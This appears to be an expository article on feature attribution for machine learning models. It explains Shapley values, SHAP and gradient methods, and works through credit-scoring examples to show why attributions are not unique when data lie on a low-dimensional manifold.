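# Feature attribution on a data manifold: SHAP, Grad-CAM and the non-uniqueness of credit

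## How feature attribution divides credit, and what the manifold hypothesis says

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine learning model by giving each component of the input a positive or negative number for its share in that output. Two widely used examples are SHAP, which works on almost any model, and Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap over an image. These methods exist because the most accurate models, such as large neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, perform so many operations that nobody can find the reason for an output by inspecting the parameters.

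Credit scoring is a standard use of feature attribution. A bank's model takes an applicant's income, debts and years in the current job, and returns a score of 61, where the average applicant gets 70. The applicant would like to know which entries pulled the score down, and by how much. An attribution might assign −12 points to debts, +2 to the job and +1 to income, which accounts for the 9-point gap. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act already establishes a right to an explanation. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score for a label such as "dog". An attribution gives each pixel or region a number, which an engineer can use to check whether the score came from the animal or from the lawn behind it.

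These numbers describe the model and are easy to overinterpret. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution, which splits one prediction into a contribution per feature, from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. A credit of −12 for debts does not by itself mean that the applicant would gain 12 points by paying them off.

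Credit is difficult to split when features vary together. If every applicant with a high income also has low debts, we can't tell from the records what either does alone, so any division of credit between them is partly a choice. Photographs are an extreme case, since neighbouring pixels almost never vary separately. Most of the dispute over attribution methods is about how to make that choice.

### The Shapley value

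The most popular rule for dividing credit comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s. A game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$ that gives every subset $S$ of the players, every "coalition", a worth $v(S)$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, offer the picture of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

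$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is what $i$ adds to $v$ by joining the coalition $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of all the players, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is a player's average contribution to $v$ over all orderings of the players.

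A game with two players fits on the back of an envelope. Suppose a scoring model looks at two yes-or-no features, a steady job and home ownership. It gives 40 points to an applicant with neither, 60 with only the job, 50 with only the home, and 90 with both. The applicant has both. Let $v(S)$ be the score of someone who has just the items in $S$. There are two orders:

- Job first: the job adds 20 points (from 40 to 60) and the home then adds 30.
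- Home first: the home adds 10 points (from 40 to 50) and the job then adds 40.

Averaging gives the job 30 points and the home 20. Together they make 50, which is the distance from 40 to 90.

Shapley's rule satisfies four axioms, and no other rule satisfies them all.

- Efficiency (some papers write "completeness"): the credits sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the output minus its reference value.
- Symmetry: if $i$ and $j$ add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get equal credit.
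- Unused feature (also "dummy", "null player" or "sensitivity"): a player who never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's credit is the sum of the credits in the two.

The axioms allow only one answer because they fix how each part of a game is divided. Any game splits into a base value plus one surplus for each coalition, which is the worth the coalition creates beyond what its smaller parts create. In the example, the base is 40, the job alone adds 20 and the home alone adds 10. These sum to 70, so the pair adds the remaining 20 to reach 90. In a game with only one of these surpluses, players outside the coalition change nothing, so they get zero. Players inside it are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total. By additivity, each player's credit in the full game is the sum of these shares. The job gets 20 plus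 half of the shared 20, and the home gets 10 plus the other half, which again gives 30 and 20.

The theorem gives a unique answer only for a given $v$. A different $v$ gives a different answer that satisfies the same axioms. In a company, one could look up a coalition's worth in the accounts, but a machine-learning model has no such record, so someone has to invent $v$.

### From a model to a game

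A model $f$ needs a complete input. It has an output for an applicant with a given income, given debts and a given job, but not for one whose income alone is known, and $v(\{\text{income}\})$ is supposed to be that missing output. Chen and colleagues state that machine learning models are not coalitional games by default. Computing a Shapley value therefore requires a rule for filling in the missing features, and three such rules are common. To state them, let $x$ be the input to explain, $x_S$ its entries in $S$, $\bar S$ the set of features outside $S$, and $X$ a random input from the data distribution.

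The simplest takes one fixed reference input $x'$, a baseline, and copies the missing entries from it:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}).$$

The hand calculation above did this with the baseline "no job, no home". Choosing a baseline is difficult. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. If the data code men as 0, being male gets a credit of 0. If the data code men as 1, an equivalent model gives being male a credit of −10. Using the average person as the baseline removes this dependence on coding, but that person is half male and half female, and no dataset contains anyone like that.

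A second rule averages over many replacements, drawing the missing entries from the data without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The results are marginal Shapley values, which many papers call interventional. In practice, one keeps the applicant's entries for $S$, fills in the rest from another applicant's record, runs the model, and repeats this over many records. This amounts to averaging the single-baseline answers over baselines from the dataset.

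The third rule draws the missing entries from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

These are conditional, or observational, Shapley values. When the job is known but the home is not, the average includes only people with a steady job. These averages are hard to estimate because a dataset may contain few or no people who share the applicant's exact entries.

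When the features are independent, the second and third rules are equivalent. The distribution of $X_{\bar S}$ given $X_S=x_S$ is then just the distribution of $X_{\bar S}$, so the two expectations are equal for every $S$ and every model. The single-baseline rule, with the average input as its baseline, agrees with the other two if the model is also linear, because in general only a linear model's output at the average input equals the average of its outputs. All three rules then give feature $i$ the credit $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, its weight times its distance from the mean.

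The scoring model from before shows how the marginal and conditional rules can differ. Suppose half of all applicants have a steady job and half own a home. If the two were independent, both rules would give the job 17.5 points and the home 12.5. Now suppose the model and the applicant stay the same, but the two features are correlated, so that 40% of applicants have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only the job, and 10% have only the home.

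| Rule for missing features | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v$(job) | $v$(home) | $v$(both) | Credit to job | Credit to home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (neither) | 40 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| Marginal | 63 | 75 | 70 | 90 | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional | 63 | 84 | 82 | 90 | 14.5 | 12.5 |

Under the conditional rule, knowing about the job alone is worth 84 points, because four in five people with a steady job also own a home. The rule therefore credits part of the home's effect to the job and part of the job's effect to the home. Each row satisfies the Shapley axioms for its own $v$.

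The unused-feature axiom changes its meaning when it is carried over from games to models. For a model, it requires that a feature get zero credit if the function $f$ does not depend on it. Under the first two rules, such a feature never changes $v$, so the requirement is met automatically. Under the conditional rule, a feature that $f$ ignores can change $v$ if it carries information about one that $f$ uses. Chen and colleagues list as a possible drawback that conditional values spread credit among correlated features even when the model does not use all of them.

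### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) made all this common practice. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it. The paper's first contribution was to show that six existing techniques all explain an output as a constant plus one number for each feature present. Three of the six already used Shapley's formula. The others were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for perturbed copies of the input, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass credit backwards through a neural network.

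They then proved that the Shapley value is the only method of this form with three properties: the credits add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. They state this result "for a given simplified input mapping", which is the rule for missing features. SHAP is therefore the unique attribution with these properties only once that rule is fixed.

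Their second contribution was computational. The formula runs over every coalition, and 30 features already have more than a billion. Kernel SHAP evaluates the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Lundberg and Lee showed that if a coalition of size $|S|$ gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

which is largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, the coefficients of the full regression are exactly the Shapley values. For images one usually groups the pixels into patches first, so that there are dozens of players and not a hundred thousand.

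Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional rule, which takes the expectation of the model's output given the known features. They then replace this with the marginal expectation by assuming that the features are independent, and offer the average input as a further shortcut for models that are close to linear. Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, attribute the switch to the difficulty of computing conditional expectations and trace the later split between the two schools to it. The estimators in the popular shap software package mostly follow the marginal rule, so a bank that reports "SHAP values" is most likely reporting marginal Shapley values.

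### The manifold hypothesis

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how far the features are from independence. The support of a data distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. If the features are independent, the support is a full box, because any value of one feature can occur with any value of another. Under the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional data such as images come nowhere near filling such a box. The survey *Manifold learning* (2023) gives the usual formulation, which is that the data are points with $D$ coordinates, drawn from a distribution supported on or close to a manifold of some much smaller dimension $d$. A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue, possibly bent. Its dimension $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. When the support is a manifold of this kind,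 it is called the data manifold.

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013), attribute the low dimension of the data to physical constraints, and give the example of pictures of one object under changing light and camera positions. Such a picture may have a million pixels, but a few numbers describing the light and the camera determine all of them. Pope, Zhu and colleagues, in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), take another argument from a standard textbook. A grid filled with random pixel values almost never looks like a photograph.

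Pope and colleagues also put numbers on it. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an image at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. They estimated its intrinsic dimension at between 26 and 43. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they got 13 to 26, and for the handwritten digits of MNIST 7 to 13. Their estimator relies on how fast a neighbourhood fills up. Doubling the radius around a data point doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. Write $r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r_k$ for the distances from a data point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The estimate at that point is

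$$\hat d=\frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1)+\ln(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\ln(r_k/r_{k-1})},$$

which they then combined over the dataset. The ranges come from different choices of $k$, between 3 and 20 neighbours.

These figures are probably too low. Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial photographs from an image generator, letting only 10 of its 128 input numbers vary, and it returned about 10. But this kind of estimator gives numbers that are too low when the true dimension is higher. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, ran it on synthetic images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom and got between 34 and 40. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that the shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable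 intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, report that estimators that use angles between neighbours overestimate the dimension instead. On simulated data of dimension 70, one way of combining distances and angles gave 22.8, and changing how it matched the angles raised that to 66.7.

Stanczuk and colleagues estimated the dimension with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Near the data manifold, the correction that removes a little noise points straight back at the manifold. They collected many of these corrections around one image, counted the independent directions they covered, and subtracted that count from the number of pixels to get the dimension. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, they got 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. The nearest-neighbour method gave 13 or 14 for the whole dataset. Kamkari,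 Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, also used a diffusion model and got an average of about 130, though they report that their estimates on images depend strongly on the type of network. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports that the dimension similarly varies between classes in three small image datasets. This variation suggests that the data lie on several manifolds of different dimensions rather than on a single surface.

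Schulte and Rügamer describe the hypothesis as still debated, and real photographs contain sensor noise, so one should claim at most that they lie close to a manifold. The exact dimension hardly matters for attribution on ImageNet, because even twenty times the upper estimate is below 1% of the pixel count. MNIST is less extreme, with an estimated 152 dimensions for 784 pixels, or nearly a fifth. Tables of loan data can also have fewer dimensions than columns, since a column that is an exact function of others, such as annual income next to monthly income, reduces the dimension of the support by one.

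### Tangent and normal directions, and the gradient

At each point on a $d$-dimensional data manifold in a $D$-dimensional input space, there are $d$ independent tangent directions, which run along the manifold, and $D-d$ independent normal directions, which are perpendicular to it. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ in a tangent direction ends at most order $\varepsilon^2$ away from the manifold. In pictures of one object under a moving lamp, shifting the lamp slightly is a tangent change that alters thousands of pixels together. Brightening only one pixel is almost entirely a normal change.

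The distinction matters for the simplest attribution, the gradient. Its components are the partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, each of which measures how fast the output changes as one input component changes alone. Computing it for a neural network takes a single backward pass. Günther and colleagues note that practitioners often prefer processed versions such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, or Integrated Gradients, which integrates it along a path from a baseline to the input, usually a straight line, and so satisfies efficiency. The components of the raw gradient do not generally sum to the output minus a reference value.

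At a point on a data manifold, the gradient splits uniquely into a part tangent to the manifold and a part normal to it. Pope and colleagues' upper estimate of the dimension of the ImageNet manifold is 43. Using that estimate, the tangent part for an ImageNet photograph lies in a space of 43 dimensions and the normal part in one of 150,485.

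## Why data on a manifold do not determine each feature's credit

Training and testing evaluate models only on inputs that can occur. Most attribution methods also depend on a model's outputs for inputs that can't occur, because they change some features while holding the others fixed. When the data lie on a manifold, such a change usually moves the input off it. Two models can therefore give the same output for every input that can occur and still get different attributions.

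### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a dataset has two columns that always hold the same number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A bank might have stored one credit-bureau score twice under different names. The support is the diagonal of the unit square, a manifold of dimension one in a space of dimension two. The input to explain is (1, 1). Consider the models

$$f_a(x_1,x_2)=a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2,$$

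one for each real number $a$. On the diagonal both features equal some number $t$, and $f_a$ returns $at+(1-a)t=t$ whatever $a$ is. No amount of data can tell these models apart.

Marginal Shapley values do differ between them. The earlier formula for linear models, weight times distance from the mean, holds for the marginal rule even when the features are dependent. Both means are 1/2, so the credits at (1, 1) are $a/2$ and $(1-a)/2$.

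| $a$ | Model | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | $3x_1-2x_2$ | 1.5 | −1 |

The coalition values explain why the last row looks odd for a model that returns the applicant's score. With only $x_1=1$ known, the marginal rule fills in $x_2$ from other records, and the average output is $3-2\times 0.5=2$, twice the highest output any real applicant can get. With only $x_2=1$ known, the average is −0.5. Neither average describes applicants who could exist.

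Conditional Shapley values are the same in all four rows. The value of either feature determines the value of the other, so every coalition except the empty one has the value 1, and each feature gets 1/4.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give a general recipe for building such families of models. If a few hidden variables generate all the features, the features satisfy constraints, here $x_1-x_2=0$. Adding a multiple of a constraint to a model's inputs changes the model's formula but not its outputs on the data. Solving a constraint for one feature and substituting the result removes that feature from the formula, which here turns the model $x_1$ into the model $x_2$. If $x_1$ recorded the applicant's gender and other columns determined it, the substitution would reduce the marginal credit for gender to zero without changing any decision.

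### The general case

For a manifold of any dimension, the size of the ambiguity follows from counting equations. Let $d$ now be the number of features and $k$ the dimension of the manifold (papers on intrinsic dimension write $D$ and $d$ for these). Take a point $x$ on the manifold and $k$ independent tangent directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$ there. We want a vector of weights $w$, one per feature, that reproduces the model's change for small steps along the manifold:

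$$w\cdot u_j=\text{rate of change of } f \text{ along } u_j,\qquad j=1,\dots,k.$$

The right-hand sides depend only on outputs at inputs that can occur. If $w$ and $w'$ both satisfy the equations, then $(w-w')\cdot u_j=0$ for every $j$, so their difference is a normal vector. Conversely, adding any normal vector to a solution gives another solution. The normal vectors form a space of dimension $d-k$, so the solutions form an affine space of the same dimension, a flat set that need not pass through the origin. The model's gradient is one solution. In the two-copies example, the only tangent direction is (1, 1), the only equation is $w_1+w_2=1$, and the solutions form a line.

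*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under mild technical conditions, any smooth function on the manifold extends to a smooth function on the whole input space, and that we can choose the extension's derivatives in the normal directions freely. Every $w$ in the family is therefore the gradient of some smooth model that matches the original on all possible data. This is easy to show on a flat manifold, where each normal vector $n_i$ has a constraint $n_i\cdot x=b_i$ that all the data satisfy. Adding $\lambda_i(n_i\cdot x-b_i)$ to a linear model changes its weights by $\lambda_i n_i$ without changing its outputs on the data.

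Anders and colleagues also show that if the original model's gradient and a chosen heatmap differ by at most 1 in each tangent direction, some model that agrees with the original on the data has a gradient whose mean squared distance from the heatmap is at most $k/d$. For ImageNet photographs, this bound is about 0.0003, using the upper estimate of 43 for the manifold's dimension $k$.

Efficiency does not narrow the family for linear models on flat supports. The vector from the mean input to $x$ is parallel to the support, so adding a normal vector to $w$ moves credit between features without changing the total. Every row of the table above therefore sums to 1/2.

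A training run ends with one particular $w$, which in the two-copies example depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times the feature's value. The two features always have equal values, so both weights receive the same updates and the difference $w_1-w_2$ never changes. A run that starts with a difference of 5 ends at $3x_1-2x_2$, while one that starts with a difference of 0 ends at the average of the two columns.

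An assumption about the world can also select a member of the family. In *The Manifold-Index Model*, Wu and Maggioni (2026) study data that fill a tube around a manifold, and assume that the expected response at a point depends only on the nearest point of the manifold. Moving in a normal direction then leaves the expected response unchanged, so its gradient lies in the tangent space. Records could contradict this assumption because inputs in the tube vary in every direction, but no record could if the inputs lay exactly on the manifold.

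### Choosing the shortest weights

Without such an assumption, one might take the shortest $w$ in the family, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squares. This $w$ is the tangent part of the gradient, because adding any normal part makes it longer. It is the same for all models that agree on the data. In the two-copies example, it gives each feature a weight of 1/2.

The trouble is that length depends on units. Let the second column hold the same quantity in another unit, $x_2=c\,x_1$, and let the model be $f=x_1$. The data lie on a line with direction $(1,c)$, so the weights must satisfy $w_1+c\,w_2=1$. The shortest solution points along the line:

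$$w=\frac{(1,\;c)}{1+c^2}.$$

Multiplying each weight by its feature gives contributions of $x_1/(1+c^2)$ and $c^2x_1/(1+c^2)$, so the two columns' shares of the output are

$$\frac{1}{1+c^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{c^2}{1+c^2}.$$

If the first column is a length in metres and the second is the same length in feet, $c$ is about 3.28 and the shares are 8.5% and 91.5%. With the second column in centimetres, the shares become 0.01% and 99.99%, and with it in kilometres, the first column gets nearly all the credit. This violates the property that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call affine scale invariance in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their example is a model that takes temperature as an input, whose attribution should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

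Dividing every column by its standard deviation first removes the dependence on units and gives each copy half the credit. But credit then depends on how many times a column is stored, since three copies would get a third each. It also depends on how "shortest" is defined. If length means the sum of absolute weights, the column with the larger numbers gets all the weight. Lasso, a regression method that penalises this sum, similarly keeps one feature from a correlated group and zeroes the rest, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) note in *The Attribution Impossibility*. The objection about units is weaker for photographs, because all pixels share one brightness scale.

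### Three requirements that cannot all hold

The two-copies example shows that no existing or future rule can meet three plausible requirements together. The two familiar ones are efficiency and the unused-feature axiom as applied to the model's function. The third is the on-manifold requirement that two models get the same attribution if they agree on every input in the support.

The proof uses only the models $x_1$ and $x_2$. They agree on the diagonal, so they must have the same pair of credits there under the on-manifold requirement. The second credit is zero because $x_1$ does not depend on the second feature, and the first is zero because $x_2$ does not depend on the first. This contradicts efficiency, which requires the credits at (1, 1) to sum to $1-1/2=1/2$.

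This argument doesn't use Shapley's formula, symmetry or additivity, so it applies to every method that gives one number per feature. Changing the reference value doesn't help unless the new value happens to equal the output. One could call the result the manifold-attribution paradox, though that isn't the name of an established theorem.

The same proof works without exact copies, whenever two disjoint groups of features each suffice to compute the model's output on the support. If photographs lay on a 43-dimensional manifold, the odd-numbered columns of pixels would almost certainly determine the even-numbered ones, so the conflict would affect nearly every image classifier.

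Each position in the debate over attribution gives up one of the requirements, or gives up crediting single features.

| Rule | Credits for model $x_1$ | Credits for model $x_2$ | Requirement given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | On-manifold |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | Unused feature |
| Zero for any feature that the others make redundant | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Efficiency |
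| One credit for the pair | 1/2 | 1/2 | None, but the pair counts as one feature |

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the marginal approach as respecting the model but not the data distribution, and the conditional approach as respecting the distribution but being somewhat less faithful to the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is wrong in general, and that the choice depends on whether someone wants to learn about a particular model or about correlations in the data. The proof partly supports this view, because it shows that no method can meet all three requirements on such data, but it doesn't settle which requirement a bank or a hospital can best do without.

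### A test on models that agree on the data

The July 2026 preprint *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* runs eleven attribution methods on small models built to expose this conflict. It starts from two criteria. The first, "on-manifold evaluation", is the on-manifold requirement. The second, "conditional separation", says that a feature's credit must be zero if the feature adds no information about the model's output once all other inputs are known.

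The inputs are two successive readings of one series, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the models forecast the next reading:

$$f_1=\beta x_2,\qquad f_2=\beta x_2+\gamma x_1,\qquad f_3=\beta x_2+\gamma\,(x_2-\delta x_1).$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the second reading is $\delta x_1$ plus random noise. For $f_3$ there is no noise, so the bracket is always zero and $f_3$ agrees with $f_1$ on the support. According to the preprint, $x_1$ should get zero credit under $f_1$ and $f_3$ and positive credit under $f_2$. These are the global scores for $x_1$:

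| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be positive) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| WinIT, FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

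The four gradient methods and the four methods in the top rows, which perturb inputs without regard to the data manifold, all credit $x_1$ under $f_3$. This was predictable for most of them, because $f_3$ gives $x_1$ the weight $-\gamma\delta$, and both gradients and marginal Shapley values depend on that weight. Since the models are linear functions written by hand, the table confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how large the effect is in trained networks.

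WinIT and FIT replace a removed reading with a draw from a learned conditional distribution, and Dynamask blurs it using nearby readings. All three give $x_1$ zero credit under $f_3$, but WinIT and FIT also give it zero under $f_2$, where it has a real effect of its own. The preprint counts Dynamask as correct on all three models because it returns a score of 0.01 for $f_2$, but counts the same score as an error when TS-MULE returns it for $f_1$.

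Its theory has a similar weakness. According to one theorem, SHAP credits $x_1$ under a model like $f_1$ whether SHAP uses marginal or conditional expectations. This is true for conditional values, but marginal values are exactly zero for a feature the model doesn't use, which matches the KernelSHAP score of 0.00. The appendix analyses a different score from SHAP, the average change in the expected output when only $x_1$ becomes known. This score is the same for $f_1$ and $f_2$ if $\gamma=-2\beta\delta$, because the direct effect of $x_1$ then reverses the sign of its total effect without changing the size.

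The "correct" answer for $f_3$ is the most questionable part. Because $x_2=\delta x_1$ exactly, each reading determines the other, so conditional separation assigns zero credit to both. The preprint gives the credit to $x_2$ because the formula of $f_1$ contains only $x_2$. But the model $\beta\delta x_1$ also agrees with $f_1$ on the support, and its formula contains only $x_1$. The on-manifold criterion requires both models to get the same attribution. Taken literally, the two criteria lead to the third row of the table of positions, which gives up efficiency.

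### Models, value functions and coordinates

People who say that attributions "are not unique" may mean any of three things, and a remedy for one leaves the others in place.

Many models can agree on one dataset, but this matters less once a bank has deployed a particular model. If that model is $3x_1-2x_2$, its marginal Shapley values are 1.5 and −1, with no uncertainty. The ambiguity returns when the bank retrains the model or someone reads the attribution as a fact about applicants. Caraker and colleagues prove that if one good model gives $x_1$ more credit than $x_2$ and another does the reverse, as $f_a$ does for $a=1$ and $a=0$, then no ranking can match every model, stay the same for all models and order every pair of features. They propose averaging credits over many trained models and accepting ties. Averaging the marginal credits of the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives 1/4 and 1/4,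 the same as the conditional Shapley values. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP can also be uninformative about the model when the class of possible models is rich.

One model can also have many value functions. For the model $x_1$ in the two-copies example, a baseline of (0, 0) gives credits of 1 and 0, the marginal rule gives 1/2 and 0, and the conditional rule gives 1/4 and 1/4. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that, because of this variety, the uniqueness theorem for Shapley values can't justify choosing any one of them. In one of their examples, the model is $y^2$ and the input is $x=5$, $y=5$. Nearly all other records have $x=1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. Knowing either feature is enough to identify the unusual record, so the conditional rule splits the difference of 22.5 between its output and the average equally, giving $x$ a credit of 11.25 even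 though the model never uses it.

Choosing the conditional rule still does not determine each feature's credit, because the credit also depends on how the conditional averages are estimated. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of ten features. When they averaged over patients who shared the known values, the other seven features also received nonzero credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data makes every value unique, so no two patients match on any feature. Every nonempty coalition then has the value $f(x)$, and all ten features get identical credit.

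Finally, one manifold can have many coordinate systems. If we replace the two copies with their mean $m$ and their difference $s=x_1-x_2$, then $f_a=m+(a-\tfrac12)s$. Since $s$ is always zero, marginal Shapley values give $m$ the full 1/2 for every $a$. This removes the disagreement between models, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ no longer get separate credits. On higher-dimensional manifolds, the choice of coordinates along the manifold also affects the credits. If a model adds two independent quantities $z_1$ and $z_2$, both get credit, but in the coordinates $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$, all the credit goes to $z_1+z_2$.

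### Features that are nearly redundant

Columns in real data are rarely exact copies of each other. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation $\rho$ is slightly below 1. Their support is the whole plane, so continuous models that agree on the support are identical. The on-manifold requirement therefore holds automatically, and the proof above no longer applies. Given enough data, regression will recover both weights.

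"Enough" can be a great deal. Fit a response as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ plus noise by least squares. The variance of the estimate of $w_1$ is larger than it would be with uncorrelated features by the variance inflation factor

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

which is 5.3 at $\rho=0.9$, about 50 at $\rho=0.99$ and about 500 at $\rho=0.999$. At 0.99, an analyst needs some fifty times as many records to know $w_1$ equally well. The uncertainty sits almost entirely in one direction. The variance of the estimated sum $w_1+w_2$ is proportional to $2/(1+\rho)$ and that of the difference $w_1-w_2$ to $2/(1-\rho)$, which at $\rho=0.99$ are 1.005 and 200. The sum describes what happens along the diagonal, where the data lie, and the difference describes what happens across it. Marginal Shapley values depend on each weight separately, so they inherit the poorly known difference.

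Caraker and colleagues derive the same expression for a different quantity. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They argue that when two features are correlated, the one the first tree splits on should get $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the credit of the other, or 10.3 times at $\rho=0.95$. In their runs with XGBoost, a popular boosting program, the ratio of split counts at that correlation was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. They treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, but at high correlations it seems too inaccurate even for that.

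A weaker form of the conflict between the three requirements remains when $\rho$ is below 1. Compare the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the point (1, 1), with the average output of 0 as the reference. At $\rho=0.99$ their outputs typically differ by $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}=0.14$. Efficiency and the unused-feature axiom require credits of (1, 0) for $x_1$ and (0, 1) for $x_2$, so each feature's credit differs by 1 between the models. The ratio between these differences in credit and output grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. Conditional Shapley values barely change between the models, from (0.505, 0.495) for $x_1$ to (0.495, 0.505) for $x_2$, because they give nearly half the credit to the feature each model ignores.

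Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, measured both effects at the milder correlation of 0.85. Their original model was $x_1$. The altered model added $5x_2$, but only outside a region that holds about 99.9% of the probability, and both models had zero test error. The interventional Shapley values here follow an assumed causal link from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and otherwise resemble marginal ones. Across 500 inputs, they always ranked $x_1$ first for the original model, but ranked $x_2$ first at more than half of the inputs for the altered model.

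Conditional values ranked the unused $x_2$ first at more than 30% of inputs, even for the original model. For the model $x_1$, the conditional credit of $x_2$ is $\rho x_2/2$ and $x_1$ gets the rest, so $x_2$ ranks first whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $\rho x_2$. At a correlation of 0.85, this happens for 32% of inputs, which is close to the measured rate.

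## The case for explaining the model on all inputs (off-manifold)

Defenders of off-manifold attribution want to explain only the model. A trained model is a function that returns an output for any input values, including values that never occur together in real records. They therefore think an explanation should show which inputs the function uses and how much each one changes the output. If the bank's model computes $x_1$, the second copy of the credit score gets zero credit, because changing it never changes the result. Defenders give up the on-manifold requirement, but they don't regard that as a loss, because two models that agree on every applicant can still be different functions.

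### Dropping a feature as an intervention

The best-known argument for this view comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They start by distinguishing an applicant's real income from the number in the model's income field. Real incomes and real debts may influence each other or share causes. But whoever calls the model sets the number in the field, and although they normally copy in the real income, they could enter anything.

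Inside this small system, the fields cause the output. Asking what some fields contribute then means asking what happens to the output when someone sets those fields and leaves the others alone. Judea Pearl's theory of causation writes such an intervention as $do(X_S=x_S)$. It cuts the link between the fields in $S$ and the applicant's real features, so the values in those fields no longer carry information about the rest. The remaining fields keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output $Y$ is

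$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. In the scoring example with correlated features, the conditional value is 84, the average score among applicants who have a steady job, while the marginal value is 75, the average score if a clerk ticks "steady job" on everybody's form. The conditional value is higher because people with steady jobs more often own homes, which has nothing to do with how the model uses the job field.

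The intervention preserves dependences among the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi show why this matters with the model $x_1x_2$ and two binary features that are always equal, each value having probability one half. Drawing both features from the same record gives an average output of 0.5, while drawing them separately gives 0.25, which would change the total that the credits must add up to.

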